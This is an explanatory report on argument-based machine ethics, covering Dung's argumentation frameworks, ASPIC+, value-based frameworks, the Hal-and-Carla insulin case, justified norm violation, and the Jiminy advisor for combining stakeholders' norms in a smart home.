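# How Artificial Agents Use Arguments to Settle Ethical Conflicts and Cooperate

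## What it means for machines to argue about ethics

Argument-based machine ethics is a way of handling conflicts between computer programs that act for different people. Programs that disagree about what they ought to do exchange reasons and objections, work out which reasons survive the objections, and act on those. The approach draws on two branches of artificial intelligence. Formal argumentation represents a debate as a mathematical object whose outcome a computer can calculate. Multi-agent systems research is the study of how programs with separate goals coordinate, bargain and follow shared rules.

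*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) gives the example of a smart home that monitors its air for carbon monoxide and one day detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. Possession is illegal in that jurisdiction. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. Suppose that one software agent acts for the family and another for the legal authorities, and that they can only trade offers. The family's agent offers to alert the parents. The authorities' agent rejects this and proposes alerting the police as well, which the family's agent rejects. There is no compromise between calling the police and not calling them, so more offers would not resolve the conflict.

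When the two agents exchange reasons instead of only demands, the authorities' agent states that a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, and that the house must report illegal behaviour. The family's agent replies that smoking for a medical purpose is not illegal. The dispute now depends on whether the smoking is medical, a fact the house may be able to check. If it is, the authorities' agent loses its reason for calling the police.

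Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2004), in *Argumentation-based negotiation*, trace the weakness of offers to assumptions in the standard models of auctions and bargaining. Those models usually assume that each agent has a complete set of preferences before the exchange starts and keeps them unchanged until it ends. Real agents may lack the information to compare two outcomes, or may want something because of a false belief that offers alone cannot correct. A car buyer, for example, may value a brand for a safety record it does not have. Giving reasons can also save effort when nobody is mistaken. In one of the survey's examples, a trade union's agent rejects a pension plan because the offer leaves working hours unchanged. Management's agent responds with a different pension plan, which it could have avoided if the union's agent had explained the objection.

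Rahwan and colleagues use "argument" for any information that may justify an agent's position or change another agent's, including promises and threats. This definition suits bargaining better than ethics, because a threat of dismissal gives an employee a motive to comply without showing that the demand is right. In this report, "argument" has a narrower meaning, a conclusion together with the premises and rules that support it.

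### Agents, norms, values and principles

An agent is a program that chooses actions, usually on behalf of a person or organisation. A stakeholder is a person or body whose norms or interests the agent must consider. Liao and colleagues count the family, the legal system and the manufacturer of the house as stakeholders. A norm is a rule about what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted in a given situation, such as "if there is illegal behaviour, alert the police". A value is something an agent treats as important, such as health, privacy or legality, and an action can promote or demote it. Norms often serve values. For example, the family's rule that nobody should call the police once the parents know serves its autonomy.

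An ethical principle is an explicit rule for judging actions when norms or values conflict. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon proposed the well-known principle that an action is permissible if whoever performs it can justify it to others by principles that no one could reasonably reject. In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) try to turn this test into a procedure for household assistants.

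Most machines that behave acceptably contain no general ethical principles. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor calls such machines implicit ethical agents. His examples include a cash machine that pays out the right amount and a cockpit alarm that warns a pilot of the ground. Their designers built the ethical considerations into the hardware or program, and the machines react in a fixed way. An explicit ethical agent has general principles or rules that it interprets to fit different situations, and it can work out a resolution when principles conflict. Moor's further category, the full ethical agent, is for beings with consciousness, intentionality and free will. He thinks the study of robot ethics can proceed without deciding whether a machine could ever be one. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor allows that the difference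 between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be only a matter of degree.

Whether an agent is implicit or explicit determines when conflicts between stakeholders' concerns must be settled. Liao and colleagues point out that designers of an implicit agent can reconcile these concerns in advance, even if this takes a lot of work, and build in the result. An explicit agent that meets new situations has to combine the concerns while it runs, and argumentation is meant to do this.

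Moor also proposed judging explicit agents by asking them to justify their decisions and assessing the justifications. He preferred this to comparing their decisions with people's, because people often disagree about the right decision. An argument-based agent suits this test unusually well, since the arguments that justify its choice are the ones that produced it. He cautioned, however, that even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose someone's next meal, that person could still rightly prefer to choose it herself.

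### Dung's argumentation frameworks

Most of this research shares the mathematics of Phan Minh Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), which leaves out the internal structure of arguments and represents only the conflicts between them. An argumentation framework is a pair AF = (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs of arguments. If the pair (A, B) is in that set, A attacks B. One can draw the framework as a graph with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows.

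Let S be any set of arguments from the framework.

- S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- S defends an argument A if, for every argument B that attacks A, some member of S attacks B.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is a complete extension if it is admissible and contains every argument that it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.
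- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside itself.

An extension is a set of arguments that an agent can accept together, and the last three definitions are alternative rules for deciding which arguments to accept. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. When the graph is finite, we can find the grounded extension by starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly until the result stops changing.

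Four arguments from the smart home make a graph small enough to work by hand.

| Argument | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| P (parents) | The child has behaved badly, so alert the parents; once they know, do not alert the police | L |
| L (law) | The child has acted illegally, so alert the police | P |
| M (medical) | The smoking is for a medical purpose, so the rule that makes it illegal does not apply | L |
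| R (recreation) | An observation shows that the smoking is recreational | M |

We start with P and L alone. They attack each other, as in the Nixon diamond, a textbook case where Nixon's being a Quaker suggests he was a pacifist and his being a Republican suggests he was not. Both arguments are attacked, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. The preferred and stable rules each give two extensions, {P} and {L}.

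Adding M to the graph breaks the tie. Nothing attacks M, so F(∅) = {M}. M attacks L, which is P's only attacker, so F({M}) = {M, P}, and applying F again adds nothing. The set {M, P} is therefore the grounded extension and also the only preferred and only stable extension, so the house should not call the police.

The sensor reading then adds R to the graph. Nothing attacks R, and R attacks M, so F(∅) = {R}. The set {R} does not defend P, because R does not attack L. It does not defend L either, because R attacks M but not P. The grounded extension is therefore {R}. Of the sixteen possible sets of arguments, eight are conflict-free and five are admissible: ∅, {P}, {R}, {P, R} and {L, R}. The set {L} is not admissible because L does not attack M. The two largest admissible sets, {P, R} and {L, R}, are the preferred extensions, and both are stable because each attacks every argument outside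 it.

An agent that follows the grounded rule now accepts that the smoking is recreational but reaches no verdict on whether to call the police. One that follows the preferred rule reaches two verdicts and needs a way to choose between them. An argument is sceptically justified if it belongs to every extension under the chosen rule, as R does here, and credulously justified if it belongs to at least one, as P and L do. Liao and colleagues include a fifth argument, in which the manufacturer sides with the family on grounds of customer privacy, and also get two preferred extensions, one for calling the police and one against. Exchanging arguments has settled the facts of the case but not the disagreement about what matters more, which a ranking of values may resolve.

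The stable and preferred rules give different results on some unusual graphs. For example, a framework might contain only one argument, which attacks itself, such as a witness's statement that nobody should believe witnesses. The only admissible set is the empty one, so that is the preferred extension. It is not stable, because it doesn't attack the argument it leaves out, and no other set is conflict-free, so the framework has no stable extension. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and, as Dung proved, at least one preferred extension, but it may have no stable extension. Dung argued that this is true of some meaningful problems, though many researchers in logic programming took the lack of a stable extension as a sign of a bug in the knowledge base.

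All these rules test an argument only against the objections that somebody has put into the graph. Before the sensor reading arrived, the family's case won under every rule, and the calculation was correct. This limit matters a good deal for ethics because the answer will be just as definite if somebody leaves out an affected person's objection.

### Building arguments from rules

Dung's framework takes the arguments and the arrows between them as given. A working system has to construct them, usually from facts, norms and rules of inference. The law's argument starts from the observation that a minor is smoking marijuana, then applies the norm that such behaviour counts as illegal and the norm that illegal behaviour requires alerting the police. Each step uses the previous conclusion as a premise, so the argument forms a chain, or a tree if a rule needs several premises.

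ASPIC+ is a general framework for building such trees. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2014) divides rules into strict and defeasible. The premises of a strict rule guarantee its conclusion. For example, if John was in Holland Park and Holland Park is in London, John was in London. The premises of a defeasible rule create only a presumption, as when we conclude that John was there because a witness says she saw him. Premises are likewise either axioms, which are beyond dispute, or ordinary premises, which are open to challenge. Norms with exceptions are naturally defeasible rules.

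An opponent can attack an argument at three places, and the smart home has a case of each.

- *Its conclusion.* P ends in "do not alert the police" and L in "alert the police". Each rebuts the other, which is why the arrow between them runs both ways.
- *Its premises.* M rests on the assumption that the smoking is medical. R undermines M by showing that the assumption is false.
- *The step between them.* M accepts that the child is smoking marijuana and offers no view of its own on whether to call the police. It undercuts L by denying that the norm leading from "smoking" to "illegal" applies in this case.

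Strict steps are immune to all this. Anyone who doubts that John was in London has to dispute that he was in the park.

Modgil and Prakken call any conflict between arguments an "attack" and an attack that succeeds a "defeat". An undercut always succeeds. A rebuttal or an undermining attack fails if its target is strictly stronger than the attacker at the point where they conflict. The system then applies Dung's definitions to the defeats. In the smart home, if the law's argument is strictly stronger than the parents', P no longer defeats L, R defeats M, and the grounded extension grows from {R} to {L, R}. If the parents' argument is strictly stronger instead, the extension becomes {P, R}, so once the facts are settled, the ranking determines whether the police come.

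Arguments made of several rules can be compared by their last rules or by their weakest parts, and the choice can change which argument wins. One of Modgil and Prakken's examples concerns a professor who snores in a university library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, and the library may deny access to people who misbehave, but another rule says that professors keep their access. Suppose the rule on denying access is the strongest of the three and the rule that snoring is misbehaviour is the weakest. The professor loses access if we compare the last rule in each argument, but keeps it if we compare the weakest parts. Some researchers hold that comparing last rules suits legal and other normative reasoning, because the conflict is between the two norms about access and doesn't involve the doubtful rule about snoring. Comparing weakest parts seems better for empirical claims, where doubt at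 any step should weaken the conclusion.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues adopt the last-rule method for their household assistant. The assistant has information that one resident has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it is talking to another person, perhaps the smoker's partner. The argument for keeping quiet is that the smoker owns this information, regards it as sensitive and has not agreed to share it. The argument for telling is that the partner could use it to make better-informed choices. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues set the smoker's concern for privacy at 3 and the partner's concern for autonomy at 2, so the assistant keeps quiet. An autonomy score of 4 would have reversed the verdict. They acknowledge that people could misstate their scores to win, that the system cannot identify relevant values missing from its initial list, and that it gives a single verdict with no back-and-forth between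 the parties.

The other widely used system is assumption-based argumentation, or ABA. Toni (2014), in *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation*, describes it in terms of rules, assumptions, and a contrary for each assumption, meaning a statement that counts against it. An argument uses rules to derive a claim from assumptions, and it attacks another argument if its claim is the contrary of one of the other's assumptions. In Toni's example, a friend offers a walker lasagna. The first argument derives "I am happy" from the assumption "I eat" and the fact that the food is good. The second derives "I do not eat" from the assumptions "I have no fork" and "my hands are dirty". It attacks the first because "I do not eat" is the contrary of "I eat". To counter this attack, the walker would need an argument for having a fork or clean hands.

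ABA thus has one kind of attack, while ASPIC+ has three, and whoever writes the rules must state as an assumption any point that can be attacked. To reproduce the undercut in the smart home, one would add the assumption "this norm applies here" to the rule on illegality and make "the smoking is medical" its contrary. This simplicity also makes computation more efficient, because many arguments rest on the same few assumptions, and a program that works on the assumptions directly avoids evaluating the shared parts repeatedly.

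### Persuasion, deliberation and negotiation

Agents exchange arguments for different purposes, which call for different dialogue protocols. A protocol sets out who may send which message and when the exchange stops. In persuasion, as Prakken puts it in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, the participants have a conflict of opinion and each tries to change the others' minds. In deliberation, they share responsibility for deciding what to do and look for a course of action that all can accept. In negotiation, they have a conflict of interest and try to reach a deal, typically over something scarce.

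One dispute can pass through all of these types of dialogue. The agents would use persuasion to settle whether the smoking is illegal and deliberation to decide whom the house should alert. If the parents offered stricter supervision in return for silence, the agents would be negotiating. Ethical conflicts cause trouble when agents mistake one type of dialogue for another, because a compromise between two interests does not establish which of two opinions is correct.

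### What counts as more than a toy scenario

The smart home and the cigarette are invented toy scenarios with few arguments, agents and values, all known in advance. Such scenarios can show that a definition works as intended, but not whether the approach would work in an actual household, hospital or company. Four measures help to judge that.

| Measure | Smart home (Liao and colleagues) | Secret cigarette (Marcos-Vidal and colleagues) |
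|---|---|---|
| Number of arguments | 5 | 12, of which 2 reach a verdict |
| Number of agents or parties | 3 stakeholders | 2 people and 1 assistant |
| Norms from outside the research team | None; the authors wrote all 8 | None; the authors wrote all 4 rules |
| Real people or consequences | None | None |

The number of arguments matters because each added argument doubles the number of possible subsets. Four arguments have sixteen subsets, few enough to check on paper, while forty have about a trillion. Good algorithms avoid listing them all, but testing a method on only five arguments gives little idea of how it would perform on five hundred. Adding agents creates more pairs that can clash and more parties with something to gain from overstating their case.

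Norms from outside the research team are a different test, because people who write both the norms and the system tend to write norms that the system can represent. Statutes, company policies and family rules contain vague terms and exceptions that nobody has listed. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) describes a related trade-off. Programmers had to supply everything that traditional agents knew, which made those agents controllable but left them stuck in situations nobody had foreseen. Agents built on large language models can produce a decision in any situation, though sometimes a harmful one, and the paper's comparison lists argumentation as absent from them and norms as not modelled. The paper argues for the older tradition, and its comparison is based on judgment, not measurements. The trade-off is still plausible, because a traditional agent cannot use a new norm until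 somebody translates it into a formal rule, while a language model can take the norm in plain words but may not apply it consistently.

Involving real people or real consequences is the hardest of the four measures to meet. A study can ask participants to judge the system's verdicts, apply the system to users' own disputes, or carry out an action that takes effect outside the laboratory. Each of these gives stronger evidence than the one before. A study can also do well on one measure and poorly on another. A simulation with thousands of randomly generated arguments is large but may involve no norm that anybody holds, while a study of twenty families and their own house rules could be informative with three arguments per dispute.

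## Arguing from values when agents rank them differently

The agents in the smart home agreed that the smoking was recreational but still disagreed about whether to call the police. The parents' argument P promotes the family's autonomy, the law's argument L promotes legality, and each attacks the other. An agent that cares more about legality has a reason to side with L, but Dung's graph cannot represent that reason.

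*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) added values to the graph. Bench-Capon drew on the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that two sides can oppose each other over a decision without either making an error of logic or calculation. In one of Bench-Capon's examples, some people want to raise taxes to promote equality and others want to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides may agree about the effects of each policy, and agree that equality and enterprise are both good, yet disagree about which matters more.

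### Value-based argumentation frameworks

A value-based argumentation framework has five parts, (AR, attacks, V, val, O). AR is the set of arguments and attacks is the set of attacks between them, as in Dung's framework. V is a non-empty set of values, val assigns one of these values to each argument, and O is the set of possible value orderings. Bench-Capon calls each ordering an "audience". Given an agent's ordering, A defeats B if A attacks B and the agent does not rank B's value above A's. An attack therefore succeeds when both arguments promote the same value, or when the agent has no preference between their values. To find out what an agent accepts, we delete the attacks that fail for it and apply Dung's definitions to the remaining framework.

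Bench-Capon assigns a special value, "fact", to arguments that only state facts. Every ordering must rank this value first, because caring about legality doesn't give an agent a reason to deny what the child smoked. In the smart home, M (the smoking is medical) and R (it is recreational) are factual arguments. Before the sensor reading arrives, M defeats L under every ordering, so even an agent that ranks legality above autonomy must accept P and not call the police. Once R has defeated M, the agent's ranking of legality and autonomy decides between L and P, just as the strength of the arguments did in ASPIC+.

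An argument is *objectively acceptable* if agents accept it under every value ordering, *subjectively acceptable* if they accept it under only some, and *indefensible* if they accept it under none. "Objectively" refers here only to agreement across orderings, not to moral truth.

An argument can be objectively acceptable even when an argument promoting a rival value attacks it. Bench-Capon shows this with a case from the legal literature. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without some, so he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, and uses hers. The argument from necessity, which promotes life, is that a person may use another's property to save a life. The argument from property attacks it on the grounds that Hal infringes Carla's rights. The argument from compensation, which also promotes property, attacks the argument from property on the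 grounds that Hal respects Carla's rights if he compensates her. If life ranks first, the attack on the argument from necessity fails. If property ranks first, that attack would succeed, but the argument from compensation defeats the argument from property. Under either ranking, Hal may take the insulin but must compensate Carla.

The framework also resolves many cases in which Dung's rules give several answers or none. Suppose that no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value, and that the agent ranks all the values without ties. Every cycle then contains an argument that attacks one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. A finite graph without cycles has exactly one preferred extension, so the agent reaches one verdict. Checking one ordering of the values is easy, but checking them all can take a long time because *k* values have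 *k*! orderings.

### A scheme for arguing about action

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2008), in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, identify the value each argument promotes by using a standard pattern for practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. In circumstances R, an agent should do action A to reach state S, which achieves goal G, which promotes value V. In a negative version, the agent should do an action because it avoids a state that would demote a value.

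The pattern separates the new state, the goal and the value, which people often treat as one thing and call "the goal". If Hal takes the insulin, then in the new state he has insulin and Carla has none. His goal is the feature of that state he wants, which is being alive. The value, life, is the reason he wants it. Two agents can want the same state for different reasons, and an objection to one reason may not affect the other.

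An opponent challenges such an argument by asking critical questions, and an unfavourable answer becomes an attacking argument. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen of these questions, which fall into six groups.

- *Circumstances.* Is R true, and is it possible at all?
- *Consequences.* Can the agent do A? Would A lead to S, would S achieve G, and would G promote V?
- *Alternatives.* Could another action reach the same state, achieve the same goal or promote the same value?
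- *Side effects.* Would A also demote V, promote or demote some other value, or rule out an action that would promote another value?
- *Legitimacy.* Is V a value that deserves promotion?
- *Other agents.* Will the others do their part?

Evidence can in principle settle questions about circumstances and consequences. Disputes about an action's side effect on another value are harder to settle, because both parties may agree that the side effect will occur but disagree about whether it matters enough to stop the action.

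### The insulin case in full

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model of Hal and Carla makes this explicit enough to compute. It describes each person by whether they have insulin, whether they have money and whether they are alive. Anyone with insulin is alive, which leaves six possible states per person and 36 for the pair. The story can start in four of these joint states, because Hal has lost his insulin, Carla has hers, and each may or may not have money.

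Hal and Carla move between states by joint actions, which combine one action by each of them but don't imply that they cooperate. There are four joint actions: both do nothing; Hal takes the insulin while Carla does nothing; Carla buys more while Hal does nothing; and Hal compensates Carla while she does nothing. If Hal doesn't take the insulin at the start, he dies. If he does, Carla dies unless he compensates her or she buys more. A move demotes a person's life if that person dies and demotes their freedom if it leaves them without money. The model has four values: Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's freedom and Carla's freedom.

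The scheme and its critical questions yield thirteen arguments.

| Argument | Content | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hal should take the insulin, or he will die | Hal's life |
| A2 | If Carla has no money, Hal should not take it, or she will die | Carla's life |
| A3 | Hal should take it and compensate Carla | Carla's life and freedom |
| A5 | If Hal has money, he should take it and Carla should buy more | Carla's life, Hal's freedom |
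| A7 | Carla should not buy more, because she would have no money left | Carla's freedom |
| A11 | If only Carla has money, Hal should not take it, because she would have to spend hers | Carla's freedom |
| A12 | Hal should take it without compensating, so as to keep his money | Hal's freedom |
| A13 | If Hal has no money, he should take it and Carla should buy more | Carla's life |
| A8 | If Hal has no money, he cannot compensate | Fact |
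| A4, A6 | Carla has money; Carla has none | Fact, known to Carla |
| A9, A10 | Hal has money; Hal has none | Fact, known to Hal |

Suppose only Hal has money. This rules out A5, which requires Carla to buy insulin, and A8, which requires Hal to be penniless. A2 attacks A1 because Carla would die. A3 attacks A2 because compensation would save her, and A12 opposes A3 because paying would cost Hal his freedom. If Hal ranks Carla's life above his own freedom, A12 fails, A3 defeats A2, and he takes the insulin and pays. If he ranks his freedom above her life, A12 defeats A3 and nothing defeats A2. If he also ranks his own life above hers, he still takes the insulin and Carla dies.

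When neither Hal nor Carla has money, no argument offers a way to save Carla. No argument then opposes A2, and Hal takes the insulin only if he ranks his own life above hers.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume a culture in which each person's life outranks their own freedom, and compare five value orderings that respect this. Applying their conditions to each starting point gives the following verdicts for Hal.

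| Hal's ordering | Neither has money | Only Carla has money | Only Hal has money | Both have money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally correct: both lives equal, then both freedoms equal | Don't take | Take | Take and compensate | Take; compensation optional |
| Self-interested: Hal's life > Carla's life > Hal's freedom > Carla's freedom | Take | Take | Take and compensate | Take, don't compensate |
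| Selfish: Hal's life > Hal's freedom > Carla's life > Carla's freedom | Take | Take | Take, don't compensate | Take, don't compensate |
| Noble: Carla's life > Hal's life > Carla's freedom > Hal's freedom | Don't take | Take | Take and compensate | Take and compensate |
| Sacrificial: Carla's life > Carla's freedom > Hal's life > Hal's freedom | Don't take | Don't take | Take only if he compensates | Take only if he compensates |

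Compensation is optional in the first row because the two freedoms rank equally in that ordering. When both agents have money, A3 and A5 attack each other and neither wins, so there are two preferred extensions.

In practice, Hal knows only whether he himself has money, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon ask which actions a value ordering justifies in every situation he might be in. If he has money, he should take the insulin and pay. Refusing to pay is defensible if Carla is rich, but only the selfish ordering supports it if she is poor. If he has no money, no choice is certain to be right. Taking the insulin may kill Carla, and leaving it may waste his life when she could easily have bought more. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking it morally excusable though not morally correct, because a rule against it would require Hal to give up his life when taking the insulin might cost Carla only money.

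Four candidate laws do no better at covering every situation. Atkinson and Bench-Capon want a law that leads to the best available outcome and treats the two parties equally. A law that permits taking the insulin and requires payment from anyone able to pay always leads to a best available outcome. But when both Hal and Carla have money, it guarantees that Carla keeps hers. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would rather permit both acts and leave the choice to Hal, though they accept that a legislature might prefer this law if it expects people to be selfish.

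### Simulations of Hal, Carla and the State

The 2008 paper also reports two computer simulations of the case, which Alison Chorley and colleagues had built in 2006. In the first, the programmers had to refine the model to block arguments that made no sense, such as one in which Hal bought his own insulin. They recorded whether the chemist was open and gave health and money three levels each instead of two. That raises the number of states, counted as before, from 36 to 450. Each agent knew the other's finances.

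The simulation confirmed the hand analysis, including the death of one party whenever neither had money. It also produced a delay that the hand analysis had not shown. When both had money, neither acted until Carla's health became critical, because Carla was waiting for compensation and Hal was unwilling to pay it. Carla then bought insulin, and Hal compensated her only if his ordering was noble or sacrificial.

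The second simulation added a third agent, the State, which could give insulin to anyone who had none and fine anyone who took another's insulin without compensating them. Its values were its citizens' lives, its own resources and its citizens' resources. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give results for two selfish citizens under three orderings of these values. When the State ranked lives first and its own resources second, it always gave Carla insulin and fined Hal if he had money. When it ranked lives first and its citizens' resources second, it gave Carla insulin and fined nobody. When it ranked its own resources first, it gave no insulin but still fined Hal if he could pay, and Carla bought insulin if she had the money.

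Carla never bought insulin if she expected the State to supply it. Hal didn't compensate her in that situation unless he was noble or sacrificial, because her life was no longer in danger. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest remedying this with punitive fines or an extra value that represents the stigma of being fined. Even a selfish Hal pays if stigma has enough weight.

Both simulations show why the critical question about other agents matters. Carla's best action depends on how she believes the State ranks its values, and if the State gave insulin only at its discretion, she would be rash to rely on it. The results follow from the modellers' assumptions, so they give no evidence about how real patients or governments behave.

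### When breaking a norm is justified

Hal arguably ought to break a norm against taking other people's property. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2016), in *When and How to Violate Norms*, argue that any agent working in an open environment will meet such cases, and that the two usual ways of making agents obey norms cannot handle them. These are to make the forbidden action impossible, or to give the agent explicit rules, often with penalties for breaking them.

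The first method, which makes a norm impossible to break, is like putting bollards at the entrance to a park to keep vehicles out. The bollards protect the people inside, but they also block an ambulance when someone there has a heart attack. The norm then damages the value it was meant to serve. A rule with a penalty would let the ambulance driver enter but give them a reason not to. An exception for ambulances would help only in emergencies that somebody had foreseen. Bench-Capon and Modgil conclude that an agent needs to reason about the values behind a norm, because the norm itself doesn't specify when to set it aside.

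Their worked example is the British rule that drivers keep to the left, which serves safety and progress. A stationary obstacle blocks the agent's lane. The agent and an oncoming driver can each continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 joint actions. If the agent continues or only slows down, it hits the obstacle. Stopping is safe but sacrifices progress. Changing lane works if the oncoming driver stops, but causes a head-on crash if that driver continues or only slows down. Mounting the pavement endangers any pedestrians. Most drivers, who rank safety above progress, would stop and wait.

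If no vehicle is coming, changing lane preserves both values, while stopping still prevents progress and driving onto the pavement is still risky. The agent therefore has a reason to break the rule by changing lane rather than by using the pavement. However, the example covers only a fragment of a traffic model, and its few possible outcomes leave out most of what makes driving difficult, such as judging whether the other driver has seen the obstacle.

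An agent that may override norms because of its values needs a defensible ranking of those values. In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (2017), Bench-Capon and Modgil propose taking rankings from court decisions, which often show which purpose of the law a judge thought more important, and from stories told to teach a moral. They prefer these sources to mining large sets of cases for patterns because they think data mining is better at finding rules than exceptions. Their method may produce several acceptable rankings, and they think some diversity among agents could be useful. They leave open how to measure how much an action promotes a value, and how to apply a ranking to situations unlike those it came from.

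One of their own examples shows that the choice of value labels can matter as much as the ordering. In Aesop's fable, the ant works all summer while the grasshopper sings, and in winter the ant refuses to share its food. If the modeller describes the values at stake as the ant's pleasure and the grasshopper's life, refusing is selfish. If the modeller instead describes refusing as promoting justice, because the grasshopper chose to live off the work of others, an agent can defend the same refusal by ranking justice above the grasshopper's life.

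### Does the ordering decide everything?

A sceptic could say that the value ordering produces the verdict and the arguments only display it. When only Hal has money, the self-interested and selfish versions of him consider the same thirteen arguments, but one saves Carla and the other lets her die. The outcomes differ only because the two versions ranked their values differently before the exchange began.

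A policy example in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2020 handbook chapter, *Value-based Argumentation*, supports the sceptic. A government wants to reduce road deaths and can install speed cameras, which intrude on privacy, or educate motorists, which costs money. If it ranks budget first, then life, then freedom, it installs cameras. If it ranks freedom above life but still ranks budget first, it does nothing, because it can't afford education and won't accept cameras. If it has enough money to rank life above both budget and freedom, both measures are defensible, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon favour education because it spares privacy. They acknowledge that the favoured policies "depend very critically on how we rank values".

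Arguing about how to order the values only postpones the problem. In extended argumentation frameworks, which Modgil introduced in 2009, an argument can attack an attack. The argument "life matters more than freedom" can therefore block attacks by arguments based on freedom on arguments based on life, and others can argue against it. *Representing Norms with Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2019) uses the same device to represent exceptions to norms. But "life matters more" and "freedom matters more" attack each other, and the version described in the handbook chapter breaks the tie by adding the agent's ordering as a further argument.

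The sceptic's claim is still too strong. The insulin verdicts change along each row as well as down each column, so an agent with a fixed ordering of values can reach a different conclusion when it learns a new fact. A self-interested Hal who has money owes compensation only if Carla has none. An exchange that revealed whether she has money would change what he does without changing his values.

Some conclusions also hold under every ordering that the parties are likely to have. Six orderings without ties rank each person's life above that person's own freedom. When only Hal has money, he takes the insulin under all six and pays for it under five. Agents with different orderings can therefore agree that he may take it. They may still disagree about whether he should pay, which depends on whether Hal's freedom outranks Carla's life. That question is much narrower than whether Hal acted well,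 and few people would openly defend the selfish answer to it.

This kind of search can also start from a set of arguments that someone wants accepted. *Audiences in argumentation frameworks* (Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne, 2007) uses a dialogue game to find which value orderings, if any, would make the whole set acceptable. An agent could use such a method to tell another agent which preferences the other's demand depends on. If the demand is not acceptable under any ordering, the agent making it should drop it, whatever its values are.

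However, agreement across orderings depends on which arguments are in the graph. In the small version of Hal's case, the argument from necessity was acceptable under both orderings. Bench-Capon then adds the objection that taking the insulin endangers Carla's life. This objection promotes life, so it defeats the argument from necessity if life ranks first. If property ranks first, the argument from compensation defeats the objection. Hal's justification now succeeds only for people who value property above life, which is odd because he is defending an act that saved his own life. Adding the fact that Carla has plenty of insulin makes his justification acceptable under both orderings again.

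The verdict can also depend on which way the modellers draw an attack between two arguments. When neither Hal nor Carla has money, one of them will die, and the morally correct ordering ranks their lives equally. Under the model, Hal should still not take the insulin, because A2 attacks A1, A1 doesn't attack A2, and an attack between equal values succeeds. Yet when Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider legislation for the same situation, they treat the two deaths as equally bad and say the law should not favour either party.

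How agents can handle different rankings depends on the kind of dialogue they are having. In persuasion, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain in the handbook chapter, the listener's ranking counts, so speakers may have to discard the arguments that convinced them and look for others that work on the listener's ranking. In deliberation, neither party's ranking takes precedence, and part of the task is to find one that all of them can accept. If the smart home's two agents agree on every fact but rank autonomy and legality differently, a value-based framework can be used to identify the ranking as the point in dispute, but they need some further procedure to settle it.

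## Combining the norms of several stakeholders: the Jiminy advisor

One way to settle such a dispute is to give the device its own ranking of values. Liao and colleagues did this in their 2019 paper on the smart home, where two sets of arguments remained acceptable, one for calling the police and one against. The house chose between them using a single ranking: legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health.

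The paper considers two ways to extend a ranking of single values to sets of values. Under the democratic principle, set V₁ is at least as good as set V₂ if, for every value in V₂, some value in V₁ ranks at least as high. Under the elitist principle, V₁ is at least as good as V₂ if V₂ contains a value such that every value in V₁ ranks at least as high as it.

Calling the police serves legality and health, while not calling them serves health and the other four values. Under the democratic principle, the house calls the police because legality outranks every value on the other side. Under the elitist principle, the two sets tie because both contain health, and no value ranks lower. If the law's argument had served legality alone, it would have won under both principles, so citing the child's health as a further reason weakened it.

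In the 2019 paper, certification authorities were expected to provide the rankings when they approved a device for sale, but the paper did not say how anyone should decide on them. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) dropped both the values and the common ranking because, they argued, stakeholders may never agree on a ranking. They compare stakeholders to sovereign states, which international law does not rank. Their advisor, named after the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience, is a software component that gives moral recommendations to another program, the agent. An avatar made up of each stakeholder's norms represents that stakeholder in the advisor, because a device cannot consult a legislature or a manufacturer every time it has to act.

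### What an avatar contains

An avatar can hold three kinds of norm.

- *Constitutive norms* classify situations. A signature under written terms counts as a contract, for example, while the same signature on a blank sheet does not.
- *Regulative norms* make something obligatory in a given situation.
- *Permissive norms* create exceptions to obligations. Someone with a duty of confidentiality may break it if a client is a danger to others.

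A knowledge engineer could collect these norms by asking each stakeholder to fill in tables. One table would match situations with features, such as "this counts as a breach of privacy", and another would match features with decisions, such as "alert the household". Formal rules are more compact than tables because one rule can cover many rows.

Arguments start from observed facts, which all the avatars share. They can then apply any number of constitutive norms, and may end with one obligation or permission. An obligation can't serve as a premise, because the fact that a company ought to register in Norway doesn't imply that it has registered. For the same reason, arguments about facts outrank arguments about classifications, and both outrank arguments for obligations. Permissions also outrank obligations, since their purpose is to create exceptions. Two arguments for obligations have equal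 priority unless something else ranks one above the other.

The advisor first checks whether the situation is morally sensitive, meaning that all the conditions of at least one constitutive or regulative norm hold. If it isn't, the agent follows its ordinary program. Many sensitive situations are still easy to resolve. For example, when a hospital's control system detects smoke and can either sound the fire alarm or alert the nurses, all the stakeholders' norms may favour the alarm.

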